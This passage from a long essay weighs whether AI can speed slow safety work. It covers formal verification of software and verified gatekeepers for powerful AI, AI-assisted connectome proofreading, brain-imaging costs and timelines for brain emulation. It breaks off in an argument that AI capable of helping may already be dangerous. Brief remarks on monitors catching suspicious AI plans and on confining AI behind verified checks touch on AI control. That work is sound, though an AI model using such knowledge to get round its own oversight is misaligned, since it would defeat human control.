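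The plan also depends on fairly complete explanations of how a network works. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy for easy formal verification, so they want to extract code from the models and run that instead. But the same messiness makes the code hard to extract.

A partial explanation of a neural network can help a monitor notice a suspicious plan, but it isn't enough for a proof, which cannot have missing steps. Some researchers are trying to make partial findings more rigorous. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, aims to extend findings about a single input to a limited neighborhood of inputs around it. Tegmark and Omohundro's other route, in which AI writes verified code and nobody has to interpret a neural network, looks much more practical after the software proofs of 2026.

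### How slowly people absorb what AI produces

A proof about a piece of software protects nobody until people use that software. In the 2024 discussion, one participant pointed out that a formal verification of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, was published in 2015, yet few people outside aerospace had adopted such methods. The participant blamed the cost and, even more, people not knowing that this kind of verification was possible. Cheaper proofs would reduce the cost but would not make the methods better known.

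People also need time to review what AI produces. Ammann warns that AI-generated work is outpacing engineering and auditing processes built for human authors. When AI reports a software flaw, for example, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm that the flaw is real, check that the patch breaks nothing else, and release a new version. Users then have to install it. If AI sends a maintainer 50 reports a week and the maintainer can handle five, a faster AI only makes the backlog grow faster.

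Proofs could shorten some of the delay in adoption. A maintainer has much less to review when a patch comes with a proof that it changes the program's behavior only on inputs that used to crash it. But replacing a working system with a verified one requires far more from people than installing a patch. In 2024 Omohundro expected that society would not replace insecure controllers for power grids and trains until some major event forced it to, and he wanted designs ready by then. Another participant thought demonstrations and tutorials would do more good, because engineers do not know how to build such systems.

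Ammann writes that a proof's value depends on which parties are willing to act on it. A regulator needs the expertise to judge the assumptions behind a proof and the authority to rely on the proof. Ammann's programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified gatekeepers, but by May 2026 it considered timely international agreement less likely. It now looks for uses, such as balancing a power grid, that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year and so give operators a commercial reason to adopt verified systems.

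Adoption will probably be fastest where one organization controls the software and can update it remotely. The developers of a messaging app can send a verified version to millions of phones in days. A grid operator has to test a new controller alongside the old one, train staff, satisfy a regulator, and schedule the change for a time when a failure would do little damage.

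## Machine learning and the tracing of neurons

In brain emulation, AI has made the most measurable difference in tracing neurons through brain images. Software has produced the first draft of these tracings for years, so most of the time AI can still save is in proofreading them.

### How images become a connectome

Software first has to align the images of the brain slices into a solid block. Slices can tear, stretch or go missing, and the stain that makes cells visible can be darker in one slice than in the next. A thin axon, the long fiber that carries a neuron's output, may then seem to jump sideways or disappear between two images. In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the mistakes in later steps to defects like these.

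The next step is segmentation. The team that made the newest fruit-fly map used a flood-filling network, which works much like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *A connectomics milestone* that the network starts at a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object. Cell membranes show up as dark lines, and the network has to learn when a faint line is a real boundary. Other networks find the synapses and work out which side of each one sends the signal.

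Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *Autoproof* that merge errors, which join different neurons, generally take people longer to fix than split errors, which cut one neuron apart. Teams therefore tune their software to join pieces cautiously, which produces many splits. For the male fruit fly, the software produced about 90 million segments for fewer than 170,000 neurons.

Proofreaders first split the false merges. Then, in focused proofreading, the software proposes pairs of segments that might belong together, and a proofreader accepts or rejects each pair. Finally, proofreaders search for the neuron that each remaining loose fragment, called an orphan, came from. This takes longer per fragment because they have no suggested match to start from.

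No team can check 90 million segments, so a finished connectome still contains errors. Teams instead aim for a target level of completeness, the share of synapses whose sending and receiving sides both belong to identified neurons. For example, if proofreaders have attached 90 percent of the sending sides to identified neurons but only 60 percent of the receiving sides, and the gaps are unrelated, the map is 54 percent complete.

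### Why long neurons are so hard to trace

Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, measured how often one of the best automatic systems goes wrong on axons in mouse cortex. It made 0.79 errors per millimetre, counting splits and merges together. That would be a good result for a short neuron. But if errors fall at random along an axon at a rate of λ per millimetre, the chance that a stretch of L millimetres contains none is e^(−λL). At 0.79 errors per millimetre:

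- A tenth of a millimetre comes out clean 92 percent of the time.
- One millimetre comes out clean 45 percent of the time.
- Ten millimetres come out clean less than once in 2,500 attempts.

If a mouse neuron's axon totals 100 millimetres, including all its branches, the software will make about 79 errors on it. For nine in ten such axons to be traced without errors, the error rate would have to be roughly 750 times lower.

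A single error can also do damage far from where it occurs. A split near the cell body disconnects it from everything beyond the break, including thousands of synapses that may be perfectly traced. Merge errors are worse because they form chains. If false merges joined neurons at random, averaging two per neuron, about 80 percent of neurons would end up in one tangled object.

Rieger and colleagues note that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds several kilometres of wiring. If we assume four kilometres, the software leaves about 3.2 million errors in that cube. At the same rate, it would leave about 1.6 billion in a whole mouse brain, which is 500 times larger.

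Success with flies does not carry over easily to mice. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain is about 6,500 times larger, according to *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024). Each mouse neuron therefore takes up about 13 times as much tissue on average. Schons estimates that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron and 40 hours or more to proofread a mouse neuron.

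The largest mouse project so far, MICrONS, mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 200,000 neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits by September 2024, or about five per neuron, and that some cells were much more complete than others. The map of a female fruit fly's brain needed about three million edits for 140,000 neurons, or 21 per neuron, although fly neurons are far smaller. So the mouse map still needs much more proofreading.

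### From a worm to the male fruit fly

The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans and took more than ten years. It cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. In 2020, Google and its partners released a proofread map of half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons. A map of a fly larva with 3,000 neurons followed in 2023, and a map of a whole female fly's brain in 2024.

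In June 2026 another team published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reports around 160,000 neurons. On 3 September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and Januszewski and Jain call it the result of a decade-long partnership.

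Human labor per neuron is a better measure of progress than the size of the maps. Huang and colleagues cite the 2020 half-brain paper's estimate of 50 to 100 person-years of proofreading. If that figure is for the half-brain itself, each neuron took four to eight hours. The 2024 female brain took 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes per neuron. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports 44 person-years for the male, or about 32 minutes per neuron.

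Labor per neuron therefore fell roughly tenfold and then stopped falling. The plateau doesn't mean AI has stopped helping, since the male fly's proofreaders did much of their work before the newest tools existed and also had to cover the nerve cord. But the newest fly map shows what older methods could do, and nobody has yet finished a whole adult brain mainly with the tools of 2025 and 2026.

The cost per neuron has fallen about 165-fold since the worm was mapped, to an estimated $100 or so for zebrafish larvae. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the drop to faster electron microscopes as well as AI. They made the estimate while proofreading of the zebrafish was still under way, and it doesn't apply to mammals. For rodents, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

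### How much proofreading AI can take over

Huang and colleagues trained Autoproof, a system from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, on 40,000 accept-or-reject decisions that proofreaders had made on the male fly, and tested it on 20,000 others. Its input is a small block of the image around the point where two segments might join, with each segment marked. It can also use the shape of the joined segments and whether the two have similar synaptic partners.

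In the test set, about 20 of every 100 proposed joins were correct. A proofreader without Autoproof has to check all 100 to find them. Autoproof can rank the proposals so that the top 20 contain about 18 of the correct joins. A proofreader who checks only those 20 and rejects the wrong ones finds about 90 percent of the correct joins with 20 percent of the work.

The 80 percent saving applies to focused proofreading, which is the easiest job to automate because each decision is a yes or a no. It doesn't include cutting apart false merges or finding partners for orphans. The model was also tested on the same fly it had learned from, so a team starting on a new brain may have to make thousands of decisions by hand first.

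Huang and colleagues then used the system on about a million orphans that no proofreader had examined. They checked a sample of 2,000 proposed joins by hand and set a threshold above which they expected fewer than 3 percent of joins to be wrong. They accepted joins above it automatically, which attached 200,000 fragments. At about 200 fragments per day, this would have taken one proofreader four years.

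The joins raised the map's completeness by 1.3 percentage points, and up to 6,000 of them may be wrong. Like Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, they improved the result but did not get the work finished sooner.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, starts with a cautious segmentation that leaves neurons in many pieces. It tries different ways of joining the pieces and scores how plausible each result's shape is for a neuron. The scoring network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. A join that gives an axon an unlikely branch gets a low score, even if the image at that spot looks fine.

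The developers estimate that PATHFINDER lets people proofread mouse tissue up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed. Rieger and colleagues divide an estimate of 300,000 person-years for a whole mouse brain by this factor and get about 3,600. This is a projection from a small volume of cortex, and it would give proofreaders only about 16 seconds for each of the 1.6 billion remaining errors. At the Janelia proofreaders' rate of 200 orphans a day, or nearly two and a half minutes each, the errors would take about 32,000 person-years.

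The estimate of 3,600 person-years could still be about right if software directs people to the likely errors and they skip fragments with few synapses. Even 32,000 person-years would be about a tenth of the original figure.

Later improvements have been smaller. Rieger and colleagues trained a generative model, MoGen, to produce artificial neuron fragments, including fragments that wrongly join two neurons. They used these as 10 percent of the bad examples from which PATHFINDER's scoring network learns. Errors fell by 4.4 percent, from 0.79 to 0.76 per millimetre, which they estimate would save 157 person-years of work on a mouse brain. A network whose bad examples were all artificial did much worse, so PATHFINDER still depends on neurons that people have proofread.

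### Testing AI models on proofreaders' decisions

General-purpose AI models could in principle proofread without any special training. Brown, Kirjner and colleagues tested this in 2025 by showing language models pictures of segments from the top, side and front. When asked which of two candidates would repair a split, OpenAI's o4-mini chose correctly about 83 percent of the time on fly data and 79 percent on mouse data. The models generally struggled to notice merge errors, and the best of them still did worse than human experts.

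In June 2026, Brown, Farkas and colleagues released a much larger collection of proofreading data in *ConnectomeBench2*, with 716,485 expert decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. They used it to train a single network that corrects splits and identifies merges with human-level accuracy across species. On data like its training data, the network is also well calibrated, meaning that joins it rates 97 percent likely are correct about 97 percent of the time. A team can therefore accept high-confidence joins automatically and send the doubtful ones to people.

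Both accuracy and calibration get worse on tissue that differs from the training data. This is a serious problem for a mouse-brain project, because most regions of the brain have no proofread examples. A badly calibrated network can be confident about a wrong join, so the team no longer knows which joins are safe. The developers found that the distance between new data and the training data predicts where this will happen, and they found ways that may reduce the number of new examples people have to label.

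Newer general-purpose models have not removed the need for training. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on microscope images from the same collection. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases, so guessing scores 50 percent. On mouse and fly tissue, the two models scored 57 to 73 percent with no examples and 62 to 76 percent with four.

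Smaller open models did much better after Li and colleagues trained them further on about 530,000 of the decisions, scoring about 95 percent on splits and 90 percent on merges. The researchers also trained versions on only a few thousand decisions each from mouse and fly, then tested them on finding merge errors in human and zebrafish tissue. The best of these scored 77 percent on human tissue and 83 percent on zebrafish, compared with 67 and 75 percent for the best small specialist network.

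Even 95 percent accuracy is too low for a program to work unsupervised. Suppose a model is 95 percent accurate on both correct and incorrect joins, and 20 of every 100 proposals are correct, as they were for the male fly. The model accepts 19 of the 20 correct joins, but it also accepts four of the 80 incorrect ones. About one in six accepted joins would be false, and each would merge two neurons.

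False alarms are an even bigger problem in the search for merge errors, which may be rare. If one place in 100 has a merge error and the model is 90 percent accurate, it will flag an average of 0.9 real errors and 9.9 false ones for every 100 places it checks. People would spend over nine-tenths of their time checking places with no error. Better models will reduce this waste, and a model that looks at the whole neuron may catch errors that aren't visible in a small image.

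### Making neurons easier to tell apart

E11 Bio, a nonprofit that Payne writes for, wants to change the images so that they need less proofreading. Its method, PRISM, uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, which works as a barcode. Technicians then use expansion microscopy, soaking the tissue in a polymer that swells so that light microscopes can see details that once required electron microscopes. Antibodies make each tag visible as a color.

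Electron microscope images are gray, so an axon that disappears at a damaged slice could continue as any of several fibers on the other side. With barcodes, the software can look for the fiber with the same combination of tags. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. If all are equally likely and the fibers of 1,000 other neurons pass near the gap, the chance that at least one of them has the same barcode is about 0.4 percent.

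The combinations will not be equally likely, and a faint tag can be misread. About 270 of the mouse's 70 million neurons would also share each barcode, so the software still has to use location and shape to tell neurons apart. Payne, one of the method's developers, hopes for millions or billions of combinations. In December 2024 he predicted that E11 Bio could map a mouse brain within five years, provided that it increased both the barcode diversity and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year, and that costs fell at least a hundredfold. The barcodes also have to be put into living cells, which is easy in a laboratory mouse but not in a person.

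### What a mouse brain would cost

The best-known budget for a mouse connectome comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British charitable foundation. Payne's adaptation of it divides the work as follows:

- Imaging would cost $300 million over five years.
- Alignment and segmentation would cost $400 million a year for two years, or $800 million.
- Proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion over 7 to 15 years.

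The total is $8.1 billion to $22.1 billion, and proofreading accounts for between 86 and 95 percent of it.

Published summaries of the report differ on the details. Schons gives the same range for proofreading but $200 million to $300 million for imaging, and says the whole project could take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives about 15 years and $10 billion. Payne's chart shows proofreading at $2 billion a year, or $14 billion to $30 billion over 7 to 15 years, which is more than the chart's stated total.

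The labor estimates differ too. *Scaling up connectomics*, Wellcome's own summary, says that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology, whereas Rieger and colleagues take 300,000 from the same report and call it the lower estimate. At $70,000 per person-year, 100,000 person-years cost $7 billion and 300,000 cost $21 billion. The range of costs may reflect this range of labor estimates, although that would not explain why Rieger and colleagues call 300,000 the lower one. Proofreading is the largest cost in every version.

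The table shows how the total changes as proofreading gets cheaper. It is based on Payne's figures for the stages and on the assumptions that the stages run one after another and that proofreading time falls in proportion to its cost.

| Proofreading | Its cost | Total cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in 2023 | $7–21 billion | $8.1–22.1 billion | 14–22 years |
| 80 percent cheaper | $1.4–4.2 billion | $2.5–5.3 billion | 8.4–10 years |
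| 84 times cheaper | $83–250 million | $1.2–1.4 billion | About 7 years |
| Free | Nothing | $1.1 billion | 7 years |

The 80 percent row applies Autoproof's saving to all proofreading, which is more than Huang and colleagues showed. The row below it assumes PATHFINDER's estimate is correct. If that estimate is even roughly right, AI has already removed most of the cost that made a mouse connectome look unaffordable in 2023. But making proofreading free, rather than 84 times cheaper, would save only another month or two, as Amdahl's law implies.

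Starting segmentation before imaging ends would cut the remaining seven years to a little over five, and using more than the 20 electron microscopes assumed in the estimate would cut them further.

Once proofreading is cheap, other costs matter more. Apart from storage, the largest would be segmentation at $800 million, although Payne expects more efficient software to make it 10 to 100 times cheaper. Storing the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, as much as all the other work in the table's last row combined. Payne therefore wants computers to compress the images as they come off the microscopes, but that would make segmentation errors harder to fix later because proofreaders need images to check against.

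Schons is more optimistic, and thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions. At $100 million, each neuron would cost about $1.40, compared with $100 for a zebrafish neuron, so the estimate relies on methods that nobody has yet used on a whole brain.

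Public projects are moving more slowly. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a program to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. PATHFINDER came out two years into that program, and it could shorten the proofreading but not the imaging.

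## What automated tracing leaves undone: imaging, neuron behavior and validation

Even if software traced every neuron perfectly and at no cost, a team emulating a human brain would still have to image one, find out how its neurons respond and learn, and test the method on animals. More money can make the imaging much faster. Experiments on living cells and animals are harder to speed up, and some of them depend on the results of others.

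### Microscope-years for a human brain

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition measures imaging work in microscope-years, the output of one microscope running nonstop for a year. It estimates that imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes would take about 80 microscope-years. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the brain's 500 cubic millimetres contain 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and a fast electron microscope captures up to 200 million voxels a second. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

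Nobody has done the mouse scan that the memo describes as already completed by 20 microscopes in four years. The four-year figure is a projection that matches the microscopes' top speed. It is slightly optimistic compared with Wellcome's 2023 plan, which Schons summarizes as 20 microscopes running for about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues give ten cubic millimetres as the next target after the one MICrONS mapped, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* projects that the US mapping program will take many years. A human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years on Wellcome's figure, or about 380,000 at 100 million voxels a second, the low end of the memo's range.

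Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue before imaging, is currently slower. The most advanced expansion method for tracing dense tissue took six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years. That estimate is based on the standard laboratory microscope used in that work. A newer type, which illuminates a whole sheet of tissue at once, collects voxels 56 times faster and would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

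| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | What teams have shown so far |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | Cubic-millimetre pieces of mouse and human brain |
| Expansion microscopy, standard optics | 900,000 | A thousandth of a cubic millimetre |
| Expansion microscopy, faster optics | 16,000 | The fast optics, but only at a resolution too coarse for dense wiring |

Spending more would shorten all of these scan times, because different microscopes can work on different blocks of tissue at once. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 of the fast microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and finish in a year, with 1,000 to 2,000 people preparing tissue. Finishing in three months would take 64,000 microscopes and four times the staff. The memo estimates that a scan with electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. Storing the images in the cloud for a year would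 cost about another $2.4 billion, even after hundredfold compression.

Spending more money can't cut the time needed to prepare and image the brain below a few weeks, because technicians have to embed each block of tissue in gel, let it swell twice and stain it, and the chemicals need hours to soak in at every step. If they cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each block would also occupy a fast microscope for nearly five days.

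The project would also need 16,000 microscopes. The world makes a few hundred comparable research instruments a year, and at 500 a year, making that many would take 32 years. The memo calls the manufacturing a modest industrial undertaking, since each instrument is little more than a laser, a camera, some optics and a moving stage. That seems right for a project with billions of dollars, but someone would have to order the machines before knowing exactly what they need to record.

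The largest uncertainty in the imaging estimates is what the scans need to record. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but not which receptor proteins sit at a synapse. Expansion microscopy can label four to six proteins in one pass, and up to about 20 with repeated staining. Schons suggests that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds of molecular labels. Labeling 200 proteins at five per pass would take 40 passes, raising the imaging time from 16,000 microscope-years to 640,000. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it missed an important protein cannot rescan it.

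A much smarter AI might find a better way to scan brains, but the memo describes this as doubtful. Magnetic resonance imaging of a living brain has a resolution of about 100 micrometres, while imaging synapses requires about 15 nanometres. Imaging with light can resolve a micrometre, but only in the outermost millimetre of tissue.

### What a wiring map leaves open

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what a connectome leaves out, including how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes to arrive, and the neurons' electrical properties.

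Most simulations of the fly's nervous system fill these gaps with a very simple model neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage rises with each incoming signal and leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Suppose the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest and a spike arrives through 30 synapses. The neuron fires if each synapse adds 0.275 millivolts, for a total of 8.25, but doesn't if each adds 0.18, for a total of 5.4.

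*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) simulated the nervous systems of a female and a male fly, using a strength of 0.275 millivolts per synapse for the female and 0.18 for the male. Each was the largest value that kept activity selective. Neither wiring map contains this value, and a real fly has no single value because its synapses differ in strength.

Researchers need recordings from living brains to set such values properly. Zanichelli and colleagues call current models "severely data-constrained", and this lack of data is the main reason nobody has emulated even a worm. Computing power is not the obstacle for small animals. Schons notes that a single 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has.

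Passive recordings are often not enough either. If two neurons tend to fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can tell these cases apart by stimulating one neuron and watching the rest. They have done this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm, and the signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicts, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

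Doing the same in a large brain is far off. The largest optical recordings capture about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a complete recording would need 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse, 700 times as many, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times as many. The obstacle is partly physical, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

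Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules. Researchers would record neuron activity in small animals, map the same animals' brains, train a model on the paired data, and apply it to larger brains that they can map but not record. The best example so far is a zebrafish larva. Researchers recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it performed tasks and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. That took more than five years and over $10 million, though Schons expects later animals to cost much less. In September 2026 Google Research still described the proofread map of the zebrafish brain as upcoming. Whether a model trained on fish could predict the behavior of human neurons is unknown.

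### Milliseconds and months

How hard it is to find the rules of neuron behavior depends on the timescale. Over milliseconds, researchers know the equations for how a neuron turns inputs into spikes, and experiments have supported them for decades. Researchers still disagree about how much detail to model, and nobody knows whether an emulation needs to divide each neuron into many compartments, which takes about 100 times as much computing as treating it as a single point. The memo describes this part as tractable and notes that people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak.

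Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and some appear or disappear over days to weeks. The brain learns through these changes, but most brain simulations leave them out. A simulation without them may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot form new memories.

The learning rules, which govern how synapses change, are much harder to measure than spikes. To see how a synapse changes over a day, a researcher would have to image it in fine detail before and after, but the microscopes that can do this destroy the tissue the first time. The rules also depend on a cell's chemistry. A change to a single amino acid in one human enzyme measurably affects how people think, and lack of sleep disrupts memory partly through its effect on protein production. Existing models of learning reproduce what synapses do under particular laboratory stimuli but have no inputs for most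 of this chemistry.

The most direct solution is to grow neurons of a known type in a dish, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. Each such measurement gives one neuron type, one treatment and one endpoint. The memo estimates what a year-long campaign would cost:

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
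| 10 million | 600 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $500 billion to $1 trillion |

Nobody knows how many measurements of neuron behavior an emulation would need. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each with ten patterns of stimulation, in ten chemical conditions, at ten moments. That makes a million measurements. If the result also depends on the neuron's recent history and the types of its neighbors, with ten possibilities for each, the total is 100 million. A good AI system could save the most money here, by choosing the most informative experiments and skipping most of the others.

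AI could save less time on experiments with neurons grown from stem cells, which need one to three months to mature however many dishes a laboratory runs at once. If the results of one batch determine what to test in the next, three batches need three to nine months for maturation alone.

The alternative is to calculate the rules by simulating the molecules inside a synapse. In the benchmark the memo uses, simulating ten seconds of activity in part of one synapse took about 2,400 processor-hours and covered only one of the chemical pathways. The memo estimates that a simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. But a simulation shows every step instead of one endpoint, and it avoids the wait for cells to grow. Better algorithms could also cut its cost by orders of magnitude, and AI is good at writing algorithms. If emulation turns out to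 go much faster than expected, cheaper simulation is one of the likelier reasons.

### What simulated worms and flies can do

The worm has had a wiring map longer than any other animal, but its simulations remain modest. OpenWorm, a project that volunteers and scientists launched in 2011, can produce basic crawling. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals passed from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. A newer model, BAAIWorm, sends signals in both directions and moves in a realistic zigzag, but it cannot learn. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a worm simulation of this kind as a model of one type of behavior, well short of a complete digital twin.

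Work on flies has gone further, though publicity has overstated the progress. In March 2026, Eon Systems (2026), a startup that wants to copy brains into software, announced an "uploaded fly" with 91 percent behavior accuracy. It credited this to little more than the wiring, the synapse counts and the simple model neuron. Two days later, the company explained more carefully in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that the walking came from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The team had chosen by hand how a few brain cells would steer those controllers, and the simulated vision had little effect on what the fly did.

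The release of the male fly's map in September 2026 prompted many demonstrations, including a virtual fly that plays the video game Beat Saber. Mineault examined them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

Research on the same maps is more informative, especially when it compares the real wiring with scrambled versions. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the circuits that move a male fly's legs and then rewired them at random in several ways. Of 40 rewired networks, 19 could produce a stronger rhythm than the real one, but the real one was best at making opposing muscles take turns. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, it scored 0.31, and no rewired network scored above 0.15. The wiring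 therefore carries information about walking, although a score of 0.31 is far from reproducing how a fly walks.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a female fly's network of 172,433 neurons into a simulated body without tuning its parameters to the task. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odor sources in a set of obstacle courses, compared with 18 percent for a rewired network. After simulated training, it avoided an odor it had previously approached.

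Muñoz Arias rebuilt this experiment and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule. The network supplied only one number, for how attractive the odor was. A rewired network could therefore fail because it got that number wrong, so the 95 percent is weaker evidence for the wiring than it looks.

In Minnick's study, seven of the 15 simulated pathways with known functions behaved as they do in a real fly. The simulated fly could not pass on the signal to jump away from a threat, because in real flies that signal crosses an electrical connection missing from the map. An odor activated 68 percent of the cells that store odor memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. The team got a realistic response only after reducing one class of synapse to 15 percent of its predicted strength.

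In Muñoz Arias's simulations, both the male and the female fly extended their mouthparts towards sugar and resisted when something pushed a leg. The male network also signaled take-off when a dark disc loomed, though it often did the same for a harmless rotating drum. Both flies tipped over when they stood with all six legs on the ground, and they needed one engineered controller to walk and another to fly steadily.

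### Why a mouse comes before a person

Mineault points out that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does and is similar from fly to fly, while much of the function of a mammal's cortex comes from learning. A method that gets the learning rules wrong might therefore emulate a fly well but a mouse badly, so even a perfect fly emulation would not show that the method works for mammals.

Researchers could test a mouse emulation directly by teaching a mouse a maze, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation knows the way. They could then give the emulation a new maze and compare its learning with that of living mice. If it failed, they could change the method and try another mouse. They could not use the same trial and error with people, because a human volunteer would have to die for the scan.

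Eighty of the faster expansion microscopes could scan a mouse brain in a month, since the work takes less than seven microscope-years. Preparing the tissue, building the emulation and testing it take longer. The memo's optimistic estimate for one such cycle is two months. Changes that build up over months, such as slow drift in an emulated animal's temperament, would be especially hard to check, because researchers would have to follow real mice for just as long to have a comparison.

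### The serial floor

The memo estimates that if AI could already do all the thinking, a human emulation would take about six months at best, and more realistically over a year. It doesn't break down these totals, but its other figures suggest a possible breakdown.

| Step | If everything works the first time | With some setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules from cultured neurons | 1 month | 3 months |
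| Scanning, emulating and testing mice | 2 months (one cycle) | 6 months (three cycles) |
| Scanning a human brain | 3 months (64,000 microscopes) | 12 months (16,000 microscopes) |
| Total | 6 months | 21 months |

The steps have to run in sequence because a mouse emulation is a poor test until it has roughly the right learning rules, and a human scan is risky until the mouse emulation works. A project could cut the 21 months to about 15 by starting to scan a human brain as soon as the first cell experiments ended, but it would stake several billion dollars and a person's brain on a method that might have recorded the wrong things.

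Six months looks too short even as a best case. It leaves no time to analyze the cell experiments or assemble the human emulation. It also requires 64,000 microscopes that do not yet exist, which would have to be ready within three months or ordered long before the project knows it will need them. The fast optics would have to work at the finer resolution, and the number of measurements would have to stay near the low end. The memo's best case also assumes that computer simulations mostly replace the experiments on living cells, which nobody has shown to be possible. One to two years seems a more sensible estimate, though the work could take much longer if the learning rules prove to be complicated.

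That timeline starts only once AI can design the experiments, run the analysis and direct the robots better than people can, and someone is willing to spend about $10 billion.

### Published dates, and the case for earlier ones

At something like present funding, estimates are far longer. Schons gives these, each of which depends on success with the smaller animal before it:

| Emulation | Date | Cost | Possible overrun |
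|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or zebrafish larva | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years |

The Allen Institute also estimates that fly and fish emulations are three to eight years away and a human emulation a few decades away. The memo's author largely accepts these dates. Their agreement with the report Schons led is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute's article draws on that report and the memo's author relied mainly on it.

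Eon Systems' 2026 plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years, reported by The Decoder, is hard to believe. The US program aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and no company has announced the thousands of proofreaders, or the proven software, that a full map would need.

There are better reasons for optimism. Schons found the idea of brain emulation absurd in 2023 but changed position after three advances in imaging and tracing. The published dates also assume modest budgets. According to the memo, spending on brain emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so a government that wanted an emulation could increase the field's budget a hundredfold and still spend little compared with the AI industry.

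The work on neuron behavior may also take less effort than it seems. People differ mainly in their wiring, and their neurons probably learn by similar rules. If so, a project could work out the rules for one brain and reuse most of them for the next. The fly simulations give some support to the hope that crude rules can reproduce much of a brain's behavior. Seven of Minnick's 15 pathways worked with one simple model for every neuron and almost no tuning.

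Early emulations could also be easier to build if they did not have to copy a particular person, because the scan would not have to meet as high a standard. Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many brains and so to have no individual's memories or personality. But generic emulations would remove much of the reason for building emulations as a safety measure, since Salamon's plan was to copy particular people whom the project had grounds to trust.

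## Whether the help comes before AI is dangerous

Once AI can design experiments and analyze the results better than people can, a human emulation might take only a year or two. But AI with those abilities could also automate most AI research, which already counts as dangerous capability. Every slow safety program that is waiting for help from AI faces some version of this problem. As an argument, it has three premises:

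1. The hard parts of the program need AI above some level of ability.
2. AI at that level can also do large-scale harm or automate most AI research.
3. After AI reaches that level, people have less time left than the program needs.

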